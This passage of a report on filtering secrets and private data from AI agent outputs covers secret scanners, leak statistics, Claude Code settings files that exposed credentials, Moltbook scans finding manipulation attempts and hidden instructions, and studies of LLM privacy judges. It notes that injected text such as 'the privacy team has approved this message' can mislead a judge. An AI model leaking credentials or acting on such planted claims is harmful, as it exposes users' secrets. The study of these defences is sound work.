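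A high entropy score also doesn't make a string secret. File fingerprints look random, so an entropy test can't separate them from GitHub's old tokens. Entropy is more useful alongside a pattern. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Meli and colleagues that combined the two and found secrets in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with an accuracy of 99.29%. That figure doesn't measure how many secrets matched none of their patterns.

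### Exact copies of secrets that the system holds

An organisation that gives an agent a password can add that password to an exact-match filter. To avoid keeping a readable list of secrets in the filter, the organisation can store a one-way fingerprint of each secret and compare it with the fingerprints of all strings of the same length in the output.

A filter needs extra entries to catch encoded keys. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the same key inside a longer text can be encoded in three different ways, depending on where in a group it starts, and the filter has to search for all three.

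Weak passwords can make the filter block harmless text. If the clinic's database password is "summer", the filter will stop an email about the summer rota. A long random key almost never matches harmless text.

### Checking with the issuer whether a key is live

A key can have the right format and a valid checksum but open nothing because its owner has cancelled it. The issuer can usually settle this. When GitHub cleaned up its own repositories, its security team built a check that could send one request per token, asking for the profile of the token's owner. The status code of the reply gave the result:

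- 200 meant that the token worked, and the reply named the account;
- 401 meant that the token was invalid or revoked;
- 403 or 429 meant that the server had blocked or limited the request, which left the question open.

The team made no further requests with the token and consulted its privacy and legal colleagues, because even a harmless request uses a credential that may belong to someone else.

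The clean-up shows how much difference such checks can make. GitHub had more than 20,000 alerts in over 15,000 repositories, but about 18,000 of the alerts came from five repositories where every secret was inactive, either a cancelled credential or a realistic fake for tests. Just over 2,000 alerts needed attention, and the clean-up took nine months. GitHub has unusually many fakes because it builds a secret scanner, so other organisations will probably have a smaller share of inactive secrets. GitHub's staff also found credentials in support tickets, bug reports and wiki pages, which are closer to an agent's prose than source code is.

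Checking whether a key still works is more useful after an output filter has acted than before. Masking a dead key in an agent's email does little harm, while waiting for the result delays the message. The result helps the staff who handle the alerts, since a live key that has left the organisation needs replacing at once.

### Known formats and generic passwords

Of these checks, only exact matching does much to catch a password that a person made up. Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026) describes how GitHub distinguishes structured credentials from generic ones. Structured credentials often have a known prefix, length, character set or checksum, while generic ones can resemble build identifiers, file fingerprints and sample values.

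A rule that flags any quoted text after `password =` will find both `password = "Thursday12"`, which may open a database, and `password = "changeme"`, which is probably a placeholder in a manual. The developers can add an exception for "changeme", but some administrators keep it as their password, and the rule then misses a real secret. As Batu Ozturkler and Shengyu Fu of GitHub write, "each exception risks hiding a real secret." Praetorian, a security company, describes the same trade-off when a pattern must end at a word boundary, which removes some false matches and some real secrets. GitHub now passes generic candidates to a trained model that reads the surrounding code.

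Real keys are harder to tell from dummy keys in free text. People who report a bug often paste the failed command, with either a real key or an invented one. *Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024), a study of 54,148 reports in which developers describe bugs and requests, says that existing methods have trouble telling them apart because they don't capture the context.

A scanner limited to known formats can be much more precise. GitHub cites a 2023 comparison of scanners by Setu Kumar Basak and colleagues at North Carolina State University, in which GitHub's scanner had a precision of 75% and the next best tool 46%. GitHub argues that its scanner finds no fewer secrets than its rivals and that more of them are real, but it quotes no recall figure from the study. Precision alone can't support that claim, because a scanner that reported one genuine key and nothing else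 would have a precision of 100%.

Matching a known key format sometimes isn't enough to identify a secret. Truffle Security, a scanning company, searched 58 billion public files from GitHub and tested the credentials it found. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, it found 69,041 live Google keys that gave access to Gemini, Google's AI model, at the owner's expense. It set aside more than three million other Google keys that worked only for services such as Maps, since developers may publish those. A rule that blocked every Google key in the collection would have been correct about 2% of the time. Whether a Google key is secret depends on its permissions, which only Google and the owner know.

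### How many secrets leak, and how many a scanner stops

Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) gives GitHub's most recent figures. A new secret turns up in public code about every two seconds, which would come to roughly 16 million a year. Push protection, which checks code before GitHub accepts it, blocks about 30% of newly detected secrets. GitHub detects the rest after they have entered the repository's history. Owners who revoke an exposed secret by hand take about 40 days on average, and about one secret in five stays valid for more than 90 days.

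The 30% is a share of the secrets that GitHub detects at some point. Push protection's recall over all leaked secrets must be lower, because that total also includes secrets that GitHub never detects.

GitHub reported more than 39 million leaked secrets for 2024. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Each company counts what its own detectors recognise, and GitHub's figure may include private repositories, so the difference between the two totals is not evidence that leaks fell from 2024 to 2025.

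TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* reports that GitGuardian also found that about 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, roughly twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. The agent may not be the cause, since people often use it to start projects and connect outside services, which is when keys tend to end up in code regardless of who writes it.

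GitHub's own data don't show a general rise in carelessness. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the number of public pushes it screened grew 2.84-fold, while the number containing credentials grew 2.59-fold. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes containing credentials. That share should have risen if AI-assisted code leaked credentials twice as often as other code and made up a large and growing part of the total. However, these figures cover only supported credential formats from known providers, so an increase in generic passwords wouldn't appear in them.

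Truffle Security's results suggest how much a good format can help once an issuer acts on it. In files from a crawl that ended in August 2025, it found 543,699 credentials that still worked:

| Type of live credential | Number |
|---|---|
| Google keys with access to Gemini | 69,041 |
| Connection strings for MongoDB databases | 51,067 |
| Connection strings for Postgres databases | 11,465 |
| Amazon cloud keys | 6,819 |
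| GitHub tokens | 260 |

GitHub blocks its own tokens by default, but not database connection strings, Google keys or private keys. A connection string typically combines a user name, a password and a server address in a fixed order, and Truffle Security found 51,067 of one kind. Much of the gap therefore reflects GitHub's choice of what to block rather than the limits of pattern matching.

Blocking is probably only one reason for the low number of GitHub tokens. The scan counted only live credentials, and some providers revoke a key automatically when GitHub reports it to them. A database password usually stays valid until its owner changes it. The median credential in the collection had been public for more than two years.

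### Two scans of Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, launched in late January 2026, on which AI agents write the posts and comments. It offers a rare record of what agents publish outside a test. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from its first nine days for eight kinds of sensitive or suspicious text. They found 25,376 possible security issues:

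| Category | Matches | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| References to system prompts (an agent's standing instructions) | 6,128 | 2,119 |
| Environment variables (settings that programs read) | 5,818 | 728 |
| Attempts to manipulate other agents | 5,105 | 1,605 |
| IP addresses | 3,521 | 193 |
| Internal web addresses | 3,109 | 282 |
| File paths | 1,036 | 397 |
| API keys | 572 | 101 |
| Hidden instructions | 87 | 58 |

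The total is a poor measure of leakage. About a fifth of the matches are manipulation attempts and hidden instructions, which are attacks and don't disclose anything. API keys, the most serious disclosures on the list, make up 2.3%. At least one had the prefix Anthropic uses for its keys.

One agent, EmpusaAI, produced 8,118 matches, almost a third of the total. They were environment variables, IP addresses and internal web addresses, not API keys. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a few operators run tools that collect credentials from other agents. But an agent that repeatedly posted the same server settings could produce a similar count, and just over half of the comments on the platform were exact duplicates of a template.

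In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and searched them with regular expressions. They also tried to validate the matches, querying the service that would have issued the key for some types of key and using the Luhn check for card numbers.

| Pattern | Matches | Distinct strings | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
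| Card number | 204 | 159 | 0 |
| Private key | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon cloud key | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GitHub token | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stripe (payment service) key | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Google Cloud key | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generic API key | 13 | 12 | Not determinable |
| JSON Web Token (a login token) | 16 | 12 | Not determinable |
| Generic password | 67 | 55 | Not determinable |

The researchers confirmed none of the card numbers or keys, although their summary lists credentials for Amazon, GitHub, Google Cloud and Stripe as present in the data. Some of the keys were several days old when they were tested, so their owners may have already revoked them. The researchers could not test generic passwords without knowing the user name and server each one belonged to.

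The count of zero for card numbers is odd, because about 16 of 159 unrelated numbers should pass the Luhn check by chance. Either the researchers required more than a valid checksum, or the strings had some regular structure that made them fail.

The difference between the scans is more informative than either total. Zhang and colleagues reported 572 API-key matches. Zerhoudi and colleagues scanned about 17 times as many posts and comments, from a period that includes the same nine days, but their counts for generic keys and the four named services add up to 26. Deleted posts and gaps in the crawl could explain some of this, but they are unlikely to explain why the larger scan found 22 times fewer matches. The most likely explanation is that the researchers wrote different patterns.

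A match can also be genuine without being a leak. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 distinct Ethereum addresses, 3,529 of them with a transaction history. An address works like a bank account number, and people publish theirs to receive payments. The correct format and a transaction history on the public ledger show that an address is real and has been used, but whether its appearance in a post breaks any norm depends on who owns it and what they wanted to keep private.

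Like a filter's alerts, the matches in these scans don't show how many leaks the patterns missed. Comparing two scanners helps only a little. Suppose scanner A finds 80 leaks and scanner B finds 60, with 48 found by both. A has found 80% of B's leaks, so if B's are a fair sample of all leaks, there are about 100 in total. But if both scanners rely on patterns, they both miss leaks that have no recognizable pattern, and the estimate of 100 doesn't include those.

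### A survey of people who run DLP software

There is much less evidence on company-wide filters, and it comes mostly from their users' own reports. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organisation had lost data, only 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left.

IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* gives the figure as 16% of reported detections, which makes it sound like a success rate for everything that DLP software detects. But the question covered only each respondent's worst incident, so an organisation that blocks a thousand card numbers a year and misses one stolen customer list would count as a failure. Respondents may also not think of a blocked transfer as data loss, which would remove many successes from the sample.

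A leak that wasn't blocked may still have been detected. IT Brew reports that organisations caught just over a third of the incidents after the data had gone. The survey also describes false alarms and pressure from business departments as limits on enforcement, so some companies probably let their filters send alerts without blocking anything, even when a pattern matches.

The survey's sponsor, Jazz Security, had an interest in the result because it sells a DLP product that it advertises as working without rules. On the survey's own page, it calls the rule-based framework "broken". Respondents did find it hard to say what reaches AI tools, and only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their organisation had sent to those tools.

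### Incidents that a rule would and would not have caught

Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it runs a command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password or key in it, to a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Many developers then published the folder.

Some of these files ended up in packages that anyone can download. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports a scan of about 46,500 packages, of which 428 contained the settings file. Live credentials appeared in 33 of these files, across 30 packages. The file records one developer's permissions and has no use in a published package, so a simple check for its name before publication would have prevented all 33 disclosures without any search of the contents. Ordinary secret scanners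 concentrate on source code and its version history, but these credentials were inside command strings in a tool's local settings.

The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub, which exposed 2,539 secrets, including the owner password of a medical-records database. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* adds that the agent often helped publish the file, since Claude had co-authored the commit that changed it in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets.

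Here a filter's success would have depended on its rules. Patterns for known formats should have caught many of the service tokens and cloud keys. But according to Apiiro, two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly miss passwords typed after `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`, because they look like ordinary words in a command. A keyword rule for those commands is easy to write once someone knows about the problem. Blocking the file by name would again have covered every case, and Claude Code tries to do this by adding the file to a list of files for Git, the version-control program, to ignore. But the list applies only on one developer's computer, so it doesn't protect a copy on another machine or a file that someone has already committed.

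Rules would have done worse with the agents on Moltbook that disclosed their own instructions. The matches that Zhang and colleagues found include mentions of SOUL.md, a file in which many of these agents keep their configuration. A filter that searched for that name would also block agents that merely discussed such files, and it would miss an agent that described its instructions in its own words. An agent's owner could do better by loading the file into an exact-match filter, which would catch copied passages but not summaries.

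Investigators found all of these cases by searching public text for a file name, a key format or a keyword. Such searches would miss leaks from private mail that contain no such pattern, so the absence of those leaks from the public record is not evidence that they are rare.

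## Comparisons with human labels: how reliable semantic judges are

A semantic judge can look for leaks that no pattern describes, such as a mention of chemotherapy in an email to an employer. Researchers test how reliable such judges are by comparing their answers with human labels for the same texts. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to not much better than chance. Much of that difference seems to depend on whether the judge was told what was private and who was allowed to know it.

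### How PrivacyChecker examines a message

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model correctly identified details as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked about them directly. When the same model wrote messages as an agent, it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases, even though it had been instructed to be discreet. Its reasoning focused on finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

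Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a prompt that makes the agent consider privacy explicitly before it acts. It has three steps:

1. The agent lists every flow of information that its message would create, giving the five parameters of contextual integrity for each.
2. For each flow, it answers yes or no to whether sharing would be appropriate, with a short reason.
3. It writes the message, leaving out or generalising everything that got a "no". An organisation can add its own privacy guidelines here.

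The worked example in Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* is an email for which the agent has both a résumé and a social security number. The résumé passes and the number doesn't. A regex could have removed that number too, so the clinic's email to John Smith's supervisor is a better illustration of what a judge adds. The sender, recipient and subject are the same for every item, and a competent judge might fill in the rest like this:

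| Information | Condition for sharing | Share? |
|---|---|---|
| Absence on Thursday | Smith asked the clinic to tell his supervisor | Yes |
| Social security number | None, and the supervisor doesn't need it | No |
| File reference | None, since it is internal to the clinic | No |
| Chemotherapy | Smith's consent, which the clinic doesn't have | No |

The new message would be "John Smith will miss Thursday's shift."

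Microsoft says the checker can go in the agent's general instructions, inside a particular tool such as the mail program, or in a separate tool that runs before the agent acts. If it goes in the general instructions, the same model writes and checks the message, so a misunderstanding about the recipient can cause errors in both steps.

### What the checker does to leakage and usefulness

Wang and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent has already gathered private material and must take a final step, such as sending an email. They compared it with the general request for discretion. Helpfulness is a score from 0 to 3. The table has five of their eight model configurations:

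| Model | Leak rate without checker | Leak rate with checker | Reduction | Helpfulness without | Helpfulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 80% | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 75% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.4% | 9.6% | 68% | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 57% | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 39% | 2.68 | 2.65 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a cut of over 75% across diverse models with no loss of performance. In their results, the cut exceeds 75% only for DeepSeek-R1, and helpfulness fell a little in all eight configurations. The method still removed a large share of the leaks with little loss of helpfulness, at least with the stronger models.

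They also read the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1. The most common failure, in 18 cases, was a bad judgment about norms: the agent had listed the sensitive flow but wrongly considered it acceptable. In 11 cases it had judged correctly but included the information anyway, and in three it had overlooked the flow. The other four resulted from instability in the small models that scored the results. In cases like the 11, where the agent has already said that a value must stay out, a plain text search for that value would catch any message that copied it.

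When the agent made its judgments silently instead of writing them down, the leak rate rose from 8.3% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 15.9% to 30.6% for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-14B. Supplying the correct list of flows cut the rates to 4.3% and 9.8%, though such a list also points the agent to the item it has to think about. General guidelines based on American privacy law lowered GPT-4o's rate by only one percentage point and left Qwen3-14B's unchanged.

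The checker was less effective in longer workflows. Microsoft ran OpenAI's o3 in a live version of the benchmark, where the agent works with tools such as Gmail and Notion. The checker cut the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may miss fewer leaks, but even a better model can't use facts it wasn't given.

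### What a judge has to be told

A judge needs three things besides the message:

- **The recipient.** Without it, the judge is as context-blind as a regex.
- **The task.** Without it, the judge can't tell necessary details from superfluous ones, which was the trouble with the separate model in Goel and Gurevych's experiment.
- **The policy.** Without it, the judge falls back on its own idea of what is private, which may differ from the company's, the user's or another judge's.

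A policy may also have to specify how much detail is acceptable. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, study rules such as "mention the person's country but nothing more precise". They arrange places, ages, ethnicities and occupations in trees that run from general to specific. An output breaks the rule if the most specific fact it reveals lies below the permitted level. For someone from San Francisco, the same words can pass or fail:

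| Output | Level disclosed | Limit set at country | Limit set at state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "based in the United States" | Country | Allowed | Allowed |
| "from California" | State | Violation | Allowed |
| "from San Francisco" | City | Violation | Violation |

Across eleven models, 62% of the violations, like the "California" one, were more precise than the rule allowed but did not give the exact private value. A filter that lists only the exact value, such as "San Francisco", would miss them. A longer list would help a lot with geography, since it could include every state and city. It would help less with an output that says a person has forty-five years of work experience, which reveals their approximate age without mentioning age.

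Fujita and colleagues divide the work between a judge and a fixed rule. The judge is told only the kind of attribute to look for, and it reports what a reader could identify from the output. It then matches that value to a place in the tree, and the rule compares the value's level with the policy's limit. Because the judge reads the output without seeing the policy, any bias it has about privacy has less influence on the verdict. This works because the policy can be expressed as a level on a scale, unlike an instruction such as "Don't embarrass the patient."

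### Agreement when the policy is written down

The best evidence for judges with a written policy comes from AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 office tasks by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026). Every task has a privacy contract that lists the information the agent may share freely and the protected items, with their actual values and the people who must not receive them. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating an engineering manager on each job candidate. Under the contract, the manager may learn the candidates' interview stage, experience and references, but not that one disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour in a background check.

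The judge, GPT-5.4, gets the contract, which the agent never sees, and the record of the run, including the exact text of everything the agent sent or wrote. To report a leak, the judge has to quote the leaked value and identify where it went and at which step.

Guo and colleagues compared the judge with human annotation on 50 tasks. In 46 of them (92.0%), the two agreed on whether anything had leaked. They also agreed on 95.5% of 157 individual protected attributes.

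Raw agreement can flatter a judge. Suppose that 90 of 100 messages are harmless and a broken judge approves everything. It agrees with a careful human on 90% of the messages without having detected a single leak. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "leak". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the broken judge, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for whole tasks, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%:

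(0.92 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.83

For single attributes, kappa was 0.887. These results are strong, but the sample was small (the 95% confidence interval for whole tasks was 81% to 97%), and all 50 runs came from one agent.

The benchmark also leaves out many of the cases people would argue about, which makes the judge's job easier. Guo and colleagues had a language model assess each item from the viewpoint of three personas, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They added the item to a contract only if all three objected to the disclosure. They included the background check because even the unconcerned persona thought it was none of the manager's business.

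The annotator agreed with the contracts on 94.3% of the protected items but still disputed some. For example, the annotator thought that a hotel could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences, and that a scholarship committee might need a detailed academic history. If the contract is wrong about such an item, a judge that follows it perfectly will block a message that a sensible person would have sent.

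The judge is consistent enough that the benchmark's results for twelve agents deserve some weight. On average, the agents leaked personal preferences in 84.7% of the cases where these were supposed to be protected and booking details in 76.5%, compared with 29.4% for social security numbers and 17.1% for credit card information. The rates are high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. But the order matches an observation by Baek and colleagues' reviewers that agents are better at protecting secrets with a familiar format. A pattern filter would still be useful for card numbers, since 17.1% is a high leak rate.

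### Agreement when each judge uses its own definition

Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement in *PrivacyEvalClaw*, a study of how automated evaluators label models' responses to prompts designed to extract personal data. They had human labels for 350 responses, 218 of them "disclosure" and 132 "no disclosure". The guard models in the table are built to label text as safe or unsafe.

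| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.022 |
| Best guard model | 69.2% | 0.343 |
| Majority of five judges | 70.4% | 0.336 |
| Best of the five judges | 80.3% | 0.599 |
| Agent that consults guard models, decoders and other tools | 85.4% | 0.708 |

An evaluator that called every response a disclosure, without reading any, would agree with the human labels about 62% of the time. The five judges' majority vote was only about eight percentage points better, and the guard models' vote did worse. Several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of responses out of 350, so the comparisons probably leave some out, but that wouldn't change the overall result.

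Five judges voting together did much worse than the best of them, a small model called Qwen3-8B. Voting corrects random slips, because different judges make them on different texts, but it can't correct a definition that most of the judges share and the human annotators don't. Qwen3-8B presumably used a definition closer to the annotators'. Identifying it as the best judge required the human labels, so an organisation that has none shouldn't count on matching its kappa of 0.599.

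Nakka and colleagues read through cases where evaluators disagreed and found two main causes. Some evaluators couldn't interpret the text, for instance when it was in code or only partly disclosed something. Others understood the text but disagreed about whether to count it as a leak when it contained private details in a fictional story, directions for finding someone's information, or redacted passages that still linked a person to a type of information.

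The gap between 0.83 and 0.336 is therefore weak evidence about which judge reads better. Guo and colleagues' judge had a list of values and forbidden recipients, and had to check whether any of those values had reached those recipients. Nakka and colleagues' evaluators also had to decide what counts as a privacy leak. Their texts were harder and the models were different, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap a written policy would close. But the judges in *AgentLeak* and in Baek and colleagues' study also looked for items that researchers had defined in advance, and they did well, which is consistent with a written policy mattering a great deal.

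### How far people agree with each other

Human labels are a matter of opinion too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate how private a text was, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included emails, medical questions, reviews and posts about mental health, and each received about 55 ratings. The raters weren't told who would read the text or why.

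The human raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. This statistic is related to kappa but can handle many raters and a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.58 among the thirteen language models that rated the same texts, and 0.84 among just the commercial models.

The scale may have added to the confusion. It defined a very private text as one with several direct or indirect identifiers, meaning details that could reveal who someone is. In one text, a woman describes her obsessive-compulsive disorder and her guilt at being a burden on her husband, but names nobody. Raters could call this text harmless if they followed the scale's wording, or extremely private if they considered the content.

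The models matched the average human rating much better than individual ratings, partly because averaging 55 opinions removes most of what is peculiar to each person. This matters because an agent acts for one person. A judge that represents average opinion well may still be wrong about whether John Smith minds his colleagues knowing that he is ill. The models also chose 3 and 4 more often than people, who preferred 1 and 2, so a filter that blocked everything a model rated 3 or above would probably annoy many of its users.

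People agree more often when they know the situation, but they still sometimes disagree. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 annotators read the user's instruction, a short story about the people involved, and two messages that agents had written in response, then marked whether each message leaked sensitive information. Two annotators gave the same answer 78.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.558.

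That figure limits what any judge can achieve. Suppose, as a simplification, that every message has a majority answer and that each annotator independently gives it with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.784

which makes a about 0.88. A perfect judge of majority opinion would therefore disagree with a single annotator on about one message in eight. AgentCIScope's judge did better than that, which is possible because the contract had already settled most of what people argue about.

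### Showing a judge how people decided

If a company can't write a complete policy, it can give the judge examples of past decisions. Tamber and colleagues tried this with four models from Google and OpenAI. Without examples, the models agreed with each other on leaks at an average kappa of 0.47, which was lower than the agreement among human annotators. When the models saw how people had labelled and explained two earlier responses to the same request, their agreement rose to 0.71.

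Agreement between judges isn't accuracy, because judges that read the same examples may simply copy the same mistakes. So Tamber and colleagues also labelled 60 responses carefully themselves and compared the judges with those labels:

| What the judge saw | Average kappa with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|
| No human labels | 0.45 |
| Human labels for another response to the same request | 0.54 |
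| Human labels for both responses, including the one it was judging | 0.59 |

The middle row is the closest to real use, where nobody has labelled the new message. The improvement is smaller than the rise in agreement between judges. The annotators' majority vote reached 0.62 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 with no examples, but 60 responses are too few to tell the two apart.

The examples were unusually relevant because they concerned the same request. A clinic that sends many absence notices could collect similar examples. For a request the clinic has never handled, the judge could rely only on the policy and its own assessment of what is appropriate.

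### A filter that knows what the recipient may learn

In most of the studies so far, judges score finished messages. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, instead used a judge as an output filter, on leaks that arise when an agent joins facts from several conversations. Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases. In one, an early conversation explains that a code name stands for a repayment schedule for rent arrears at a neighbourhood centre. Later conversations connect the user to the code name and mention a date. The user then asks for a message to a letting desk about a changed payment date. The message doesn't need to mention the arrears. No single conversation links them to the user, but an agent that remembers all the conversations can make the connection.

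Yang and colleagues counted a disclosure as complete only if the answer linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. They tested six memory systems and used the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the answers for all of them.

The filter, called a critic, was a separate and stronger model. It received the task, the recipient, the purpose, a description of what this recipient was entitled to know, and the names of the necessary, prohibited and disputed fields, but not the secret values. It could keep an answer, delete exact passages, or substitute a refusal if deletion left nothing useful, but it couldn't rewrite anything.

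| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Complete disclosures in 5,184 answers | 546 | 5 |
| Refusals on 204 ordinary content tasks | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Completion of those 204 tasks | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Completion of 84 tasks that also require leaving out private details | 21.4% | 54.8% |

The critic removed about 99% of the complete disclosures, and refusals on content tasks rose by roughly three percentage points. The small drop in completion on those tasks could be due to chance. The large gain in the last row comes from the scoring, since those tasks include deleting a private detail.

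Yang and colleagues also tested masking or generalising personal values in the agent's memories before it read them, whether or not the task needed those values. With a memory system called A-Mem, this reduced complete disclosure to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2% and refusals rose from 7.2% to 26.9%. The critic, which knew the task, also left no cases of repeated complete disclosure with A-Mem, and refusals rose only to 7.9%.

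Such a filter may perform slightly worse in daily use. The critic received 24 answers to each task together, with instructions to judge each one separately, but a filter on live messages would receive only one. The count of complete disclosures also excludes answers that reveal the arrears and the place but not the date. Three language models graded the results, one of them the same model as the critic, and no person systematically checked their grades. The agent was weak, completing only about one content task in seven before filtering, so filtering could affect a capable agent's completion rate differently.

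MemJoin also covers only cases where the agent joins the facts itself and states the result in a single answer. A critic that checks one message at a time would still miss a secret that the recipient pieces together from several messages.

### Traces that aren't in the meaning of the text

Even a careful reader misses some leaked information. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 routine writing tasks along with random selections from 15 facts about an invented user, such as health conditions and financial events. They tested whether the output showed that a particular fact had been in the model's input.

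They measured success as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing. A language-model judge that looked for explicit mentions of the fact scored 0.058, recognising 8.2% of the facts that were present with a 2.4% false-positive rate. A decoder trained on the model's outputs scored 0.319. It detected some facts that the text never mentioned. Those facts had apparently changed the model's wording or style in ways that a person wouldn't notice.

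This is the practical counterpart of noninterference, which forbids any influence of the secret on the output. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the decoder's score came with false alarms on about 32% of the absent facts. When Fairoze and colleagues held the decoder to the judge's false-positive rate of 2.4%, it recognised 14.0% of the facts, compared with the judge's 8.2%. The experiment covered one user profile and one model, and tested only whether a fact had been present. An ordinary recipient such as Smith's supervisor has no such decoder, so a clinic has more urgent leaks to prevent. But a clinic that needs certainty can't rely on either kind of filter and would have to keep the fact out of the agent's input.

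### Manipulation, repeated secrets and changing verdicts

Judges can also be misled by the text they read, a weakness that simple rules such as regexes largely avoid because they only match patterns. If an agent copies a web page containing the sentence "the privacy team has approved this message", the judge may treat that claim as true. Yang and colleagues told their critic to ignore instructions inside the answers, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that it will.

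A judge can also repeat the secret in its report. Guo and colleagues require their judge to quote what leaked, and they attribute some of its accuracy to the quoting. The judge's report then contains the candidate's criminal record, so whoever stores it has to protect it as carefully as the original file. A pattern filter can avoid this by recording only the type and position of a match.

Finally, a judge may give different verdicts on the same message, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Meisenbacher and colleagues ran every text through each model five times and averaged the ratings. A filter could do the same, but it would need several times as much computation. In MemJoin, one case counted as a disclosure only after the critic had edited the answers. The critic could delete text but not add any, so the graders most likely judged the remaining text differently the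 second time.

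## Measured costs and false alarms, and ways to combine rules with judges

Running a judge several times on each message is practical only if each run is quick and cheap. Current judges take seconds, while rules take a fraction of a millisecond. For many organisations, though, the time people spend on false alarms is probably the larger expense.

### Delay per check

In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) timed filters that remove personal details from a text before a language model receives it. They used an ordinary processor and 100 invented résumés of about 520 characters each. A set of regular expressions took a median of 0.20 ms per résumé. Adding an entity recogniser that looked only for people's names raised this to 13.48 ms, and Presidio took 37.59 ms. A typical call to the language model takes 9,120 ms, so even Presidio would add only 0.4% to the wait.

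The regular expressions missed 100 of the 900 personal details, all of them names of people listed as references. The other filters found all 900, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform on other texts, because every résumé followed the same template and the references came from a list of five names. The researchers also had to write a list of exceptions, because the recogniser labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

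Small classifiers are almost as fast. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels eight kinds of personal data and credentials and can run on a laptop. In the sample run in its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it took 65.1 ms to process a seven-word sentence. An organisation that defines private data differently has to retrain the model, because users can't change its labels at run time.

Judges are much slower than rules. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports delays from 1.5 seconds for a small Gemini model to 5.9 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight Anthropic model. These judges were looking for malicious prompts, so their accuracy doesn't carry over to leaks, but the delays would probably be roughly similar.

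| Check | Delay | Text checked |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 0.20 ms | Short résumé |
| Regular expressions and a name recogniser | 13.48 ms | Short résumé |
| Presidio | 37.59 ms | Short résumé |
| Privacy Filter | 65.1 ms | One sentence, one run |
| Judge | 1,500–5,900 ms | Prompt |

The speed gap is smaller when the conventional tool is also a hosted service. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), Google's DLP service took 0.16 seconds per column of a data table, compared with 0.46 to 2.94 seconds for language models that considered the context.

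An agent can also need many checks per task. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends running the same filter on every output channel. If an agent produces 20 outputs one after another, regular expressions add about 4 ms in total, while a judge that takes 1.5 seconds per check adds 30 seconds. A judge could check some logs afterwards, but it has to check an email before the agent sends it.

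### Price per check

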